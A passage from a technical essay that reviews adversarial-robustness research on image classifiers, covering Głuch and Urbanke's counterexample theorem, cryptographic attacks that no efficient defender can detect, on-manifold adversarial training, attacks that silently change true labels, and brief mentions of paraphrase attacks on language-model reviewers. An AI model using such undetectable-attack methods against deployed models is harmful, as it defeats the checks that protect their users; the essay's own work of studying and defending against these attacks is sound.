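- in some round, the distribution of the attacker's inputs differs from the distribution of random counterexamples to $f_t$.

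This follows almost immediately from the learning theorem. If the attacker's inputs have the right distribution in every round, the attacker is a random counterexample oracle, so the learner succeeds by the theorem. Otherwise, the inputs have the wrong distribution in at least one round.

The more ambitious reading uses an idea from cryptography, where a scheme is secure if breaking it would require solving a problem believed to be hard. Here the hard problem is learning a classifier with error $\varepsilon$ from order $d\cdot\mathrm{polylog}(1/\varepsilon)$ ordinary examples, and we assume the attacker cannot do this. If the attacker could imitate the natural errors of every $f_t$, it could play both sides of the game by itself, using one ordinary example per round, and end up with such a classifier. This contradicts the assumption, so its imitation must fail in some round. Głuch and Urbanke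 conclude that the procedure can defend against attackers with limited learning ability.

That assumption is hard to satisfy with the bound they prove. At any error rate that matters in practice, the bound is larger than the roughly $d/\varepsilon$ random examples that ordinary learning needs, so an attacker with as many examples as the game has rounds could learn the task unless it lacked the computing time. At the conjectured rate of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the assumption could hold for some tasks even at an error of 0.1%.

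Many attackers also don't need to learn, because a person who knows what is in a photograph is already a nearly perfect classifier. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that an attacker with such a classifier $g$ can look for inputs where $f$ and $g$ disagree, and that $f$ may then be impossible to defend. They think some limit on the attacker is unavoidable, so they assume that the task is hard. But this assumption excludes the pirate, who can easily tell whether an altered video still shows the fight.

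### What a failed imitation proves

Even if the assumption holds, the second outcome of the corollary is a weak defence. The attacker that submits the same error every time fails to imitate natural errors in the first round, unless the model has only one error. This satisfies the corollary even though the attack succeeds on every attempt.

The corollary requires only that the two distributions are not identical, so the difference between them can also be far too small to notice. If they differ by one part in a billion, telling them apart reliably would take at least hundreds of millions of attacks. The defender would also need natural errors for comparison, and at an error rate of 0.1%, collecting 1,000 of them takes about a million labelled examples.

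The corollary also doesn't identify the round in which the imitation fails. It gives the number of different functions in the game as polylogarithmic, but for a target error of 0.001 the algorithm's formula gives about 22 million, again with unknown constants set to 1. Nearly all of these are the deliberately altered votes that the learner would never deploy. An attacker could imitate the errors of every real vote and fail only on an altered one.

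The first outcome doesn't give robustness either, because it limits only the standard error. In their February 2021 preprint, Głuch and Urbanke mention a classification task on two concentric spheres where a classifier's errors have tiny probability, but in high dimensions a constant fraction of all inputs lie close to an error.

The preprint calls an attacker that imitates natural errors "strong", and describes it as one of the strongest imaginable. The preprint argues that a defender could learn to recognise any other pattern in the attacks, whereas a learner that could recognise its own natural errors would already have corrected them. It adds that practical attacks are probably of this kind, because researchers find them so hard to defend against. This last step is doubtful, because digits covered in adversarial noise are hard to defend against but look nothing like the ordinary digits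 that a classifier gets wrong.

The conference version calls the same attacker "restricted". The new name reflects the fact that the matching distribution is a condition imposed on the attacker for the learner's benefit. An attacker free to choose any error can do everything this one can, and can also return the errors from which the learner learns least. The conference version also drops the preprint's plan to turn the result into a detector, which relied on the claim that adversarial examples are "distinguishable from mere errors". The old name was partly justified, since imitating natural errors takes considerable skill and would make attacks hard to spot. But these imitations are also excellent training examples, so it is safer to read the corollary as a statement about training data.

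### Making detection part of the definition

Głuch's later papers (under the spelling Gluch) close the gap in the second outcome by redefining a successful defence. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), the defender publishes a classifier $f$, the attacker replies with a batch of inputs, and the defender decides whether to raise an alarm. The classifier must have standard error at most $\varepsilon$, and the defender must not raise the alarm on natural batches. Against every attacker up to a given size, either $f$ must misclassify at most a fraction $7\varepsilon$ of the batch or the defender must raise the alarm. If the attacker fills the batch with copies of one misclassified input, the defence now succeeds only if the defender raises the alarm.

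Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask when such defences exist. They measure computing power by the size of the circuit that each side uses. Inputs can again be anything, and the defender both answers each input and decides whether to flag it. Their result for classification with two labels says that every learnable task has at least one of the following:

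- a transferable attack, meaning a single attack that fools every much smaller defender and that none of them can tell from natural inputs;
- a defence that withstands every much smaller attacker, in the sense that the model answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flags them at a different rate from natural inputs.

"Much smaller" means roughly the square root of the winning side's circuit size. If the winning side has a circuit of size $10^{12}$, the result covers opponents with circuits of size well below a million. The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game, as in the argument about symmetric counterexamples. Either the attacker or the defender has a good mixed strategy, and a mixture of relatively few circuits approximates it well enough.

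The guarantees are weak in absolute terms. With one choice of constants, either the model's error on the attacker's inputs is at most 54%, or the two flag rates differ by at least 0.1 percentage points. Answering at random would give an error of 50%. Another choice lowers the error limit to 25%, but the guaranteed difference in flag rates falls to 0.005 percentage points, which could take hundreds of millions of inputs to detect. Gluch and colleagues also don't limit how often the defence flags natural inputs.

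### Attacks that no efficient defender can detect

A transferable attack can exist even for a task that is trivial to learn. Gluch and colleagues build one from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Each natural input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted copy of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a model can get every natural input right by reading the visible one. The attacker encrypts one random bit and shows a second, independent one, which makes that model wrong half the time. No efficient defender can do better than chance on these inputs, or tell them from natural ones, without breaking the encryption.

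This rules out the detector for every task hoped for in the preprint, but it does not contradict the guarantee for Rejectron, because Rejectron relies on a program that always finds the best-fitting hypothesis in the class. Here that hypothesis decrypts the second bit, so finding it would break the encryption.

Computational hardness can also help the defender. According to Głuch and colleagues, Garg and colleagues (2020) used digital signatures to construct classifiers that withstand every attacker with realistic computing time, although no classifier for the same task withstands an attacker with unlimited time. That result concerns bounded perturbations of natural inputs, and Głuch and Urbanke point out that it covers only artificial distributions. Bubeck and colleagues (2019) constructed other artificial tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it.

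### Computing after the attack arrives

Much of Rejectron's power comes from acting after it receives the test inputs. Gluch and colleagues show that computing after the inputs arrive can be necessary when an input has many valid answers, as in text generation. In their example, inputs and answers are stages of a long calculation that parallel computing cannot speed up, and a valid answer to stage $\ell$ must reach at least stage $\ell+\sqrt{\ell}$. A published model can supply only stages computed within its training budget $S$. The attacker feeds the model its own answers until it fails, which takes order $\sqrt{S}$ steps. The attacker then encrypts the input that caused the failure, so that the model cannot identify which stage it has received.

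A defender that may compute after receiving the input can continue the calculation from that input, working on the encrypted data without decrypting it. This takes about $\sqrt{S}$ further steps, up to factors that depend on the input length. Under standard and less standard cryptographic assumptions, this defender resists attackers that defeat every published model that has the same training budget and takes sufficiently little computation to run. The same separation cannot occur in classification, because each input has only one correct label. If two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and a fixed defence can use such disagreements to flag attacks.

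The defender in this example calculates its answer from scratch, so it is a poor model of a neural network that reasons for longer. Gluch and colleagues report that experiments on real systems have had mixed results. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models usually became more robust when they used more computation on a query, though some attacks could shorten or divert their reasoning. McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that the extra computation helps mainly when training has already made the model robust to the kind of input under attack. Croce and colleagues (2022) examined image classifiers that adapt to each input and found none that improved on fixed defences once the attacker took the adaptation into account.

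## Does training on realistic adversarial images improve accuracy?

Głuch and Urbanke present their theorem partly as an explanation of an earlier experiment. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained classifiers on adversarial examples that were plausible images. These classifiers made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images than normally trained ones, whereas adversarial training on pixel noise usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

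The experiment relies on the idea that realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Most 28-by-28-pixel images look like static. Those that look like letters form something like a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold. Tilting a letter or changing its width moves it along this surface. An adversarial example that stays on the surface is called an on-manifold example.

### Searching the generator's codes

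An attack along the manifold requires a description of it. Stutz and colleagues built one dataset, FONTS, for which they had an exact description. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with 112 random combinations of shift, shear, scale and rotation for each letter in each typeface, or 1.12 million images in all (*Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, 2019). A rendering program draws every image from a typeface, a letter and six numbers that describe the transformation. The attacker changes these numbers, which does not change the letter.

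No such program exists for handwritten digits (the EMNIST dataset), small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) or photographs of faces (CelebA), so Stutz and colleagues trained image generators called VAE-GANs for them. Each generator has an encoder, which compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, its latent code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. They trained the decoder to reproduce the original image and to fool a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell decoded images from real ones.

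The attack looks for a small change $\zeta$ to the code that makes the decoded image as hard as possible for the classifier $f$:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta}\ L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big).$$

The attack again uses projected gradient descent, but the gradient passes through the decoder as well as the classifier, so each step changes the code instead of the pixels. The norm limit $\eta$ also applies to the code. Stutz and colleagues ran up to 40 steps per image and trained on half clean and half attacked images.

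The experiments used a separate generator for each class, so that changing the generator's input code for an image of a 5 would produce another 5. With one generator for all classes, the attack changed the true class of some images, and test error on FONTS and EMNIST was slightly higher than with normal training.

### Fewer mistakes on ordinary images

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on 100 to 40,000 images and found that on-manifold training gave lower test error than normal training on the same number of images. Głuch and Urbanke repeated the Fashion-MNIST part with the original code. On-manifold training had lower standard test error than both normal and norm-bounded adversarial training at most training-set sizes, and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell faster as the training set grew. The replication confirms that the result can be reproduced, but because it used the same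 code, it would share any flaw in the original design.

Stutz and colleagues also compared many networks and found that those with lower test error were harder to fool with on-manifold attacks. This held across several architectures and attack norms, and is expected because an on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary mistake found by deliberate search. The success rate of pixel attacks was not related to test error. For simple fully connected networks, it stayed close to 100% whatever the test error, unless the network had been adversarially trained on pixel attacks. When attackers had to create their images using a different network, success rates on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST sometimes fell from over 80% to under 10%, and both patterns became much weaker.

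Stutz and colleagues have an argument for why pixel attacks leave the manifold. Suppose the network has learned its task well enough that its loss is about the same, close to zero, at every point of the manifold near $x$. If $x'$ is another such point, the mean value theorem says that somewhere between them the gradient of the loss satisfies

$$\nabla L\cdot(x'-x)=L(x')-L(x)=0.$$

As $x'$ approaches $x$, the difference $x'-x$ becomes a direction along the manifold, so the gradient at $x$ is perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows it leaves the manifold at a right angle. On FONTS, the point on the manifold closest to a pixel-attacked image was usually very near the original image.

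The argument assumes a flat loss, so it doesn't cover places where the network still makes ordinary mistakes, which are the places on-manifold attacks search for. It does suggest why training on pixel attacks can be a poor way to learn the original task, since these attacks move images off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found that training with a weaker pixel attack, which stopped as soon as the network's answer changed, gave better accuracy but less robustness than training with one that ran for all 40 steps.

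### Is the theorem at work here?

Głuch and Urbanke argue that an on-manifold attacker is close to a random counterexample oracle, because every successful attack returns a plausible image that the classifier gets wrong. They acknowledge that the attacker may return these images with different frequencies than the oracle would, but think it reasonable to assume that the difference is small in many applications.

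The attacker's counterexamples could easily differ a lot from random ones. The attacker starts from an ordinary image and searches nearby, so it finds mistakes that many images are close to. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of images. Most of these, 0.9% of all images, are letters in odd typefaces that the attacker can't reach from other images. The other 0.1% lie along a border that it can reach from 20% of images. An oracle that draws random counterexamples would return an odd typeface 90% of the time, but about 96% of the mistakes the attacker finds would be border cases. The classifier would then train almost entirely on a tenth of its mistakes, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

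Another difference is that the theorem counts counterexamples, each with a correct label supplied from outside, while the experiment counts the original labelled images, from which the attack can make any number of new ones. A training run that goes through 10,000 images 20 times, with half of them attacked, uses about 100,000 attacked images. In the theorem's terms, that is 100,000 queries on top of the 10,000 random examples.

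These queries are only possible because the generator's images can be trusted to match their labels. Building such a generator requires a lot of knowledge. Someone with a perfect generator for each class could classify a new image by checking which generator was most likely to have produced it, without training a classifier.

The training procedure also does not resemble the voting algorithm in the proof, because Stutz and colleagues update one network. The clean half of each batch may partly serve the same purpose as that algorithm's altered queries, since it reinforces answers the network already gets right.

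Głuch and Urbanke mention most of these differences, but they read the experiment as evidence that their theorem holds for a wider range of learning algorithms, including neural networks. The results can't support that conclusion, because any good way of adding varied images could also lower the error at most training-set sizes. Głuch and Urbanke leave open whether a similar separation can be proved for on-manifold training itself.

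FONTS would allow a much more direct test. A program could render random letters, keep the ones the current classifier gets wrong, and train on those. These would be true random counterexamples. At an error rate of 1%, finding each one would take about 100 renderings, which requires little compute. Plotting the error against the number of counterexamples would show whether the error falls exponentially.

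### The attack or the generator?

A simpler explanation for the lower error is that the generator was trained on more data than the classifier. Stutz and colleagues provide one set of trained generators per dataset with their code, and its main FONTS experiment trains classifiers on as few as 250 images. They apparently used the same generators for every training-set size.

The training schedule supports the same conclusion. Stutz and colleagues trained the FONTS generators for 10 passes over the data in batches of 100. If 250 images had been divided among the ten class-specific generators, each generator would have seen about 25 images and received ten updates, far too few to learn to draw a letter. The generators almost certainly learned from many more images, so a classifier nominally trained on 250 images would also have received information from all of those. The exact FONTS renderer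 provides even more information, because it encodes every transformation that leaves a letter unchanged.

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by keeping the generator and removing the attack. Each image's code is changed at random, within the same limit $\eta$, and the classifier trains on the resulting images. Stutz and colleagues ran this control on FONTS and EMNIST and found that the random changes were not effective, so the attack's search for mistakes does contribute something.

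It is still unclear whether the attack would help without the generator's extra data, because it may just be a better way to extract information from that data. Testing the attack with a generator trained only on the classifier's own images would settle this. Judging by the released generators, the original experiment probably did not include such a run.

*Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (Yüksel, Stich and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison between random and adversarial changes on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of photographs. It used a normalizing flow, a generator made entirely of reversible steps, so encoding and then decoding an image returns exactly the same image. A VAE-GAN returns only an approximation. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

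| Training method | 5% of the training images | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| Rotations and flips | 64.1 | 95.2 |
| VAE-GAN attacks, as in Stutz and colleagues | 58.9 | 94.2 |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 73.4 | 95.9 |
| Random changes to the flow's codes | 70.1 | 96.3 |
| Adversarial changes to the flow's codes | 80.4 | 96.6 |

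With the full training set, most of the gain over rotations and flips comes from the generator. Random changes made with it add 1.1 percentage points, and the attack adds another 0.3, or 30 of the 10,000 test images, which is little more than chance would produce. With only 5% of the training images (2,500), the attack adds 10.3 points more than random changes do, far too many to be chance. Both methods used the same kind of flow, so extra knowledge in the generator probably doesn't explain the gap between them, though it may explain part of their lead over the other methods.

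However, the random method changed the codes much more than the attack did. The flow's code for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. The random method added noise of up to 0.25 to each, for a total $L_2$ length of about 10, while the attack had an $L_2$ limit of 1. The attack did better with changes a tenth as long, so random changes may need to be much longer than adversarial ones to help. This could be why random changes did nothing for Stutz and colleagues, who gave them the same limit as the attack.

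The method of Stutz and colleagues did worse here than simple rotations and flips. Yüksel and colleagues attribute this to the VAE-GAN's inexact reconstructions. They also ran the VAE-GAN with the default settings for CelebA, and settings tuned for CIFAR-10 might have done better. Still, the result shows how much the method depends on the quality of the generator. They add that even on the original small datasets, on-manifold training did not always beat normal training.

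### Larger images and rendered scenes

Dual manifold adversarial training, a method from 2020, avoids the reconstruction problem by changing the dataset. It replaces each natural photograph with the closest image a trained generator can produce. Every training image then has an exact code, so the method can attack both the code and the pixels. Training on either attack alone did not give enough robustness. A classifier trained on both coped better with new kinds of attack and was also more accurate on unmodified images than one trained on pixel attacks alone. At test time the classifier receives images directly, without the generator.

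Poursaeed and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, made adversarial images with style-based generators, which control coarse features such as shape and pose separately from fine ones such as colour and texture. This lets the attack change an image at a chosen level of detail. They reported that training on these images improved accuracy on clean images, and on images from other sources, in classification, segmentation and object detection.

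Both methods depend on a generator already trained on a large collection of images. The diffusion models that now produce most synthetic images are trained on much larger collections. A classifier trained on adversarial images from such a model may be learning indirectly from hundreds of millions of photographs that the classifier's developers never collected. Researchers should therefore at least compare adversarial images with random images from the same model before attributing any improvement to the attack.

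A renderer avoids some of this uncertainty because people specify how it builds an image. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi and colleagues tested a car detector for autonomous driving on synthetic road scenes. Their program chose a background, a car, its position and settings such as brightness, then rendered the picture and ran the detector. If the detector failed, the program stored the picture for retraining and recorded the settings in an "error table". Patterns in the table, such as frequent failures with one model of car, showed where to look for more mistakes. Nobody had to label the pictures by hand, because the program had set the car's position itself.

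When the program picks its settings at random, this is almost exactly the oracle in Głuch and Urbanke's theorem, with the renderer's output as the distribution $D$. The failures are random counterexamples, so there is no need to assume anything about how an attack distributes them. Dreossi and colleagues found that retraining on the failures improved the detector more than conventional augmentation did. But the theorem's guarantee would apply only to scenes from the renderer, and a detector that makes very few mistakes on those can still fail on real roads that look different.

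### Pixel noise can raise accuracy too

Xie and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* that training on pixel attacks can improve accuracy, so adversarial images don't have to be realistic to help. Their method, AdvProp, trains on clean images and norm-bounded attacks together but treats the two differently inside the network.

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values using their average and spread in the current batch. Attacked images produce different averages from clean ones, so the statistics of a mixed batch suit neither. AdvProp uses a separate set of normalization layers for attacked images and shares all other parameters between the two kinds. It discards the extra layers after training, and the network then runs as normal.

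On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, AdvProp raised a large network's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The gain was 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that researchers selected because an earlier network got them wrong. On-manifold training is supposed to address natural errors like these, yet the network's adversarial training used only noise.

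So an attack doesn't have to produce realistic images to improve accuracy. Part of the usual loss of accuracy seems to come from using the same statistics in one network for two very different kinds of input. This fits the finding that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but it weakens the conclusion that only on-manifold attacks can help with the original task. A fair test of realistic attacks would therefore compare them with both AdvProp and ordinary adversarial training.

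### Counterfactual training

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to make a model's counterfactual explanations more sensible. These explanations describe what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant how much less debt would have led to a loan. Such advice is useless if an applicant with those changes would not resemble anyone who has repaid a loan, or if it requires the applicant to become younger.

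During training, the program picks an example and a target class, then changes the example step by step until the model assigns it to that class with enough confidence. The finished counterfactual $x'$ and an unfinished version $\tilde{x}$ from along the way have different uses. Leaving out a term that keeps the training stable, the model minimizes

$$L(x,y)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{div}(x^+,x')+\lambda_2\,L(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}).$$

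The middle term compares the finished counterfactual with a real example $x^+$ of the target class, which trains the model so that its counterfactuals resemble real examples. The last term is ordinary adversarial training on the unfinished counterfactual and its label $\tilde{y}$. The designers can also mark features such as age as unchangeable, and the model then learns to rely on them less.

Altmeyer and colleagues report that counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible, that reaching a different answer without touching protected features took 19% less change to the input on average, and that robustness to adversarial examples improved throughout. Conventional training is a weak baseline for the robustness claim because the objective includes an adversarial training term, which should improve robustness by itself. A comparison with a model trained on that term alone would be more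 informative.

None of these three findings concerns accuracy on unmodified inputs. On that question, Altmeyer and colleagues cite earlier work by Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), who found that adding counterfactuals to the training data can help image classifiers generalize. Here, too, it would help to know how much of the gain remains when the added examples are generated without using the model's mistakes.

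## What if a structured attack changes the correct label?

Głuch and Urbanke's oracle returns only true errors, but a real attack program has no access to the correct label of the image it produces. It changes an image with a known label and keeps that label. The label usually still applies within a small norm ball, but a generator, an edit or a paraphrase can easily make it wrong, so someone has to check it.

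An attack that changes the correct label can produce false counterexamples and miss real ones. Suppose an attack alters a picture of a 3. If people still see a 3 and the model now answers 5, the attack has found a genuine counterexample. If the picture has become a 5 and the model answers 5, the model is right, but the program records a success and adds the picture to the training data as a 3. If the picture has become a 5 and the model still answers 3, the model is wrong, but the program discards the picture because the answer hasn't changed.

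### Generated images of the wrong class

Song and colleagues tried to keep their generated images in the intended class by penalising those that a second classifier assigned to a different one. They then generated 1,000 images of each digit to fool each of two certified classifiers, which come with a proof that small perturbations cannot change their answers on many images. Human raters labelled the digits and could choose "N/A" if they saw none. In a trial on ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct. On the generated images, the majority saw the intended digit in 86.6% of cases for one classifier and 88.8% for the other, so 11% to 13% of the supposed counterexamples had the wrong label or no clear label. The rate varied a lot by digit, with the intended digit recognised in more than 96% of the 8s but only 48% and 57% of the 1s.

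A generator that is nearly always right can still produce many false counterexamples, because the attack keeps only images where the classifier and the intended label disagree. Suppose the generator draws the wrong digit 1% of the time, and the classifier misclassifies 1% of correctly drawn digits. Then about half of the disagreements come from generator errors, and this share grows as the classifier improves. Song and colleagues argue, under strong assumptions, that the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator. Their overall results are consistent with this, but for the 1s generated to attack one of the classifiers, the intended label was wrong or unclear slightly more than half the time.

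### Invariance attacks

An invariance attack changes the true class of an input while the model's answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that such attacks exist even inside commonly used norm balls. Their program takes an MNIST digit, slightly rotates and shifts training images of other digits to line them up with it, and finds the closest one. It then moves the original towards that image as far as the norm limit allows.

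Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. With the usual $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3, 21 of 100 attacks succeeded, and with a limit of 0.4, 37 did. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit, and 88% of these attacks succeeded at 0.4.

Robust training made models worse at recognising the new digits. On the successful attacks at 0.3, a normally trained network agreed with people 33% of the time, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues never did. These percentages come from only about 20 images, but other tests gave similar results. When attacks changed about 26 pixels by any amount, the normal network agreed with people 80% of the time, compared with 27% for a network trained against $L_2$ attacks. Networks did worse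 as the training budget increased. Training with a budget of 0.2 increased errors on invariance attacks at 0.3 and above.

One of the models was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated attacks within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. However, it matched the labels that people gave the altered images only 63% of the time on these attacks and 12% on the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that perturbations of up to 0.4 never change the correct label.

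Tramèr and colleagues use a simple task to explain how such a model can do well on ordinary test digits. Each input has two important features. The first is $+1/2$ or $-1/2$, and its sign is the true class. The second is $+1$ or $-1$ and has almost nothing to do with the class in the world at large, but nearly always matches it in a tidied-up dataset. A model that uses only the second feature is accurate on that dataset, and no perturbation of up to 0.99 can change its answer. Yet a perturbation slightly above 0.5 can change the true class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be such a feature, since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well.

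If designers know which features are irrelevant, they can vary them during training. Networks trained on rotated and shifted digits, in addition to noise, agreed with people more often. But with large noise budgets, they still did worse than an undefended network.

### How often people misread attacked images

The usual budget can also be too large on photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly classified 73.71% of test images under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the classifier. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

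By this standard, 727 of the images, or 28%, were invalid. Most of these showed nothing clear, but 39% of them were deceptive, meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. Assuming people would have recognised every image the classifier got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%. The team projects that, as computing power grows, robustness will level off at about the same figure.

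Three raters from the team that built the classifier are a small and not very independent panel. The images are also tiny, and some are hard to recognise before an attack. But every rater's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so the attack caused much of the confusion. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that attacks fool people more easily when the attacked network has had robust training. Robust training makes a network less sensitive to meaningless changes, so an attack on it has to change something that matters to people too. More robust models may therefore produce worse training data when attacked. Preliminary results from Bartoldson's team suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images.

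### Looking modified and changing class

In human studies of newer attacks, participants are mostly asked whether an image looks modified, which reveals little about whether its label is still correct. A lizard that has been turned bright red is obviously modified but still a lizard. A picture that looks natural may also show the wrong animal. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged 91.5% of clean images to be original, compared with 57.0% of images from DiffAttack, a diffusion-based method, and 19.0% from the paper's own attack. Fazlija and colleagues also asked about modification, but they describe one diffusion attack, ACA, as producing entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Images like these most need their original labels checked. Neither study gives a rate of changed labels that can be compared with the 11% to 13% for older generators.

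Some studies of text attacks check whether the rewritten text keeps its meaning. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), three annotators compared rewritten paper abstracts with the originals. The paper's own attack preserved meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrasing, but PAIR, an attack with no explicit rule about meaning, did significantly worse. A hand check of 310 prompt pairs in *SPARTA* (2025) showed that an automatic paraphrase detector had low precision, so it accepted many rewrites that people rejected. Some of PAIR's longer rewrites read like riddles.

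Edits that are supposed to change the class can also fail. In an example from *Truth or Twist?* (2025), a language model inserted "stock market" and "National Exchange" into a sports story to turn it into business news, but the story was still about a baseball game. The inserted words may mislead people who don't recognise the pitcher's name, while a language model acting as judge may try to reconcile the two topics, so people and automatic judges can make different mistakes.

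### What wrong labels do to a learner

Suppose a learner has 1,000 possible thresholds on the points 1 to 1,000 and always proposes the middle one of those that remain. Against an opponent, each answer reveals only which side of the proposal the true threshold is on, but ten correct answers are enough to find it.

Suppose the true threshold is 200, the learner proposes 500, and a false counterexample labels point 500 negative. The learner discards every threshold up to 500, including the true one. If all the later answers are correct, it eventually lowers its proposal to 501, which mislabels about 30% of the points. One more correct counterexample then rules out 501. No thresholds remain, which shows that some answer was wrong, but not which one.

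If each answer is independently wrong with probability $q$, a learner that discards every threshold contradicted by an answer still has the true one after $k$ answers with probability $(1-q)^k$. A noise-tolerant learner can instead give each threshold a weight and lower that weight when an answer contradicts the threshold, so a few wrong answers do not eliminate the true one. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017) show in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* that learning from corrections is possible for classifiers, rankings and clusterings whenever each correction is right with probability above 1/2.

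Such a learner needs more answers because each one carries less information. An answer that is wrong with probability $q$ conveys at most

$$1+q\log q+(1-q)\log(1-q)$$

bits, and picking one of 1,000 thresholds takes about 10 bits. The table compares the two learners. Its last two rows use roughly the shares of doubtful labels that Song's and Bartoldson's teams found.

| Share of wrong answers, $q$ | Chance that the truth survives ten answers | Minimum answers for a noise-tolerant learner |
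|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 90% | 11 |
| 5% | 60% | 14 |
| 12% | 28% | 21 |
| 28% | 4% | 69 |

A cruder method is to ask each question seven times and accept the majority answer. With $q=12\%$, it takes 70 answers and finds the right threshold about 95% of the time.

These overheads are modest only because the errors are independent. If a generator always draws a certain kind of 1 so that it looks like a 7, asking again gives the same wrong label. The learner is then in Balcan and Hanneke's harder setting, where counterexamples lose their exponential advantage. Głuch and Urbanke's algorithm would fail even with independent errors, because in every round it needs a hypothesis that fits all of its counterexamples. With millions of counterexamples and 12% wrong labels, almost certainly no hypothesis would fit them all.

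### What it costs to get the labels right

The table compares four remedies. The price of human checking comes from a study by Fazlija and colleagues, in which 50 people each rated 100 images at a total cost of about £215, or roughly 4p per rating.

| Remedy | Cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Five people label each image | About 22p per image | 0.4% on ordinary digits; probably more on attacked images |
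| Constraints on the generator | Weaker or less varied attacks | 11% to 13% for Song and colleagues |
| An exact specification | Somebody has to write a renderer or a set of rules | None, if the specification is right |
| Leaving out disputed images | 28% of successful attacks for Bartoldson and colleagues | An average rater still misreads about 17% of the rest |

Checking 100,000 attacked images at 22p each would cost about £22,000, and adversarial training needs new images whenever the model changes. Even the 500-example training set in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) took ten people to label.

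Automatic checking is far cheaper than human checking. Fazlija and colleagues report that a GPT-4o rating costs less than a fifth of a US cent. However, GPT-4o detected the modification in only 29% of the images from AdvPP, the least noticeable of their six attacks. Whether a judge can identify the class is more relevant here. GPT-4 gave the original label for 44% of the images that had fooled Bartoldson's classifier, while people averaged about 64%. Newer models may do better, but an automatic judge can share the weaknesses of the model under attack.

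Constraining a generator reduces label errors without anyone looking at the images. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, found that steering a diffusion model towards a competing class can introduce features of that class. Their alternative searches only for small changes to the model's original prompt. It fooled classifiers about as often, with better image quality as measured by FID. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images and does not measure whether any one image still shows the right object. The attack that looked most modified to Fazlija's raters scored best on a closely related measure.

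With an exact specification, such as the FONTS renderer or the rules of Go, checking each new example takes almost no effort. The designer still has to set sensible limits, since rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9.

Nobody has such a specification for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues prove that one natural kind, a distance measure that always puts two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a measure and one labelled example of each class, we could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

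The labellers can also abstain. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a contest in which classifiers tell birds from bicycles, and its dataset includes only images that the labellers unanimously called an obvious bird or an obvious bicycle. This makes the remaining labels much more reliable. But the discarded images are often near the border between classes, so the learner gets little help in placing that border.

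## Does training against one kind of attack protect against another?

Even if every adversarial example has the right label, training on one kind of attack may protect a network against other kinds, have no effect on them, or make the network more vulnerable to them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained separate CIFAR-10 networks on three kinds of attack. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly under attack. The $L_1$ norm adds up the changes to all pixels, and the $L_\infty$ budget is 4/255, half the usual one. The whole-number figures above zero were calculated from averages in the paper.

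| Trained on | $L_\infty$ noise | $L_1$ noise | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| $L_\infty$ noise | 71.0 | 19 | 9 |
| $L_1$ noise | 53.4 | 66.2 | – |
| Rotations and shifts | 0 | – | 83 |

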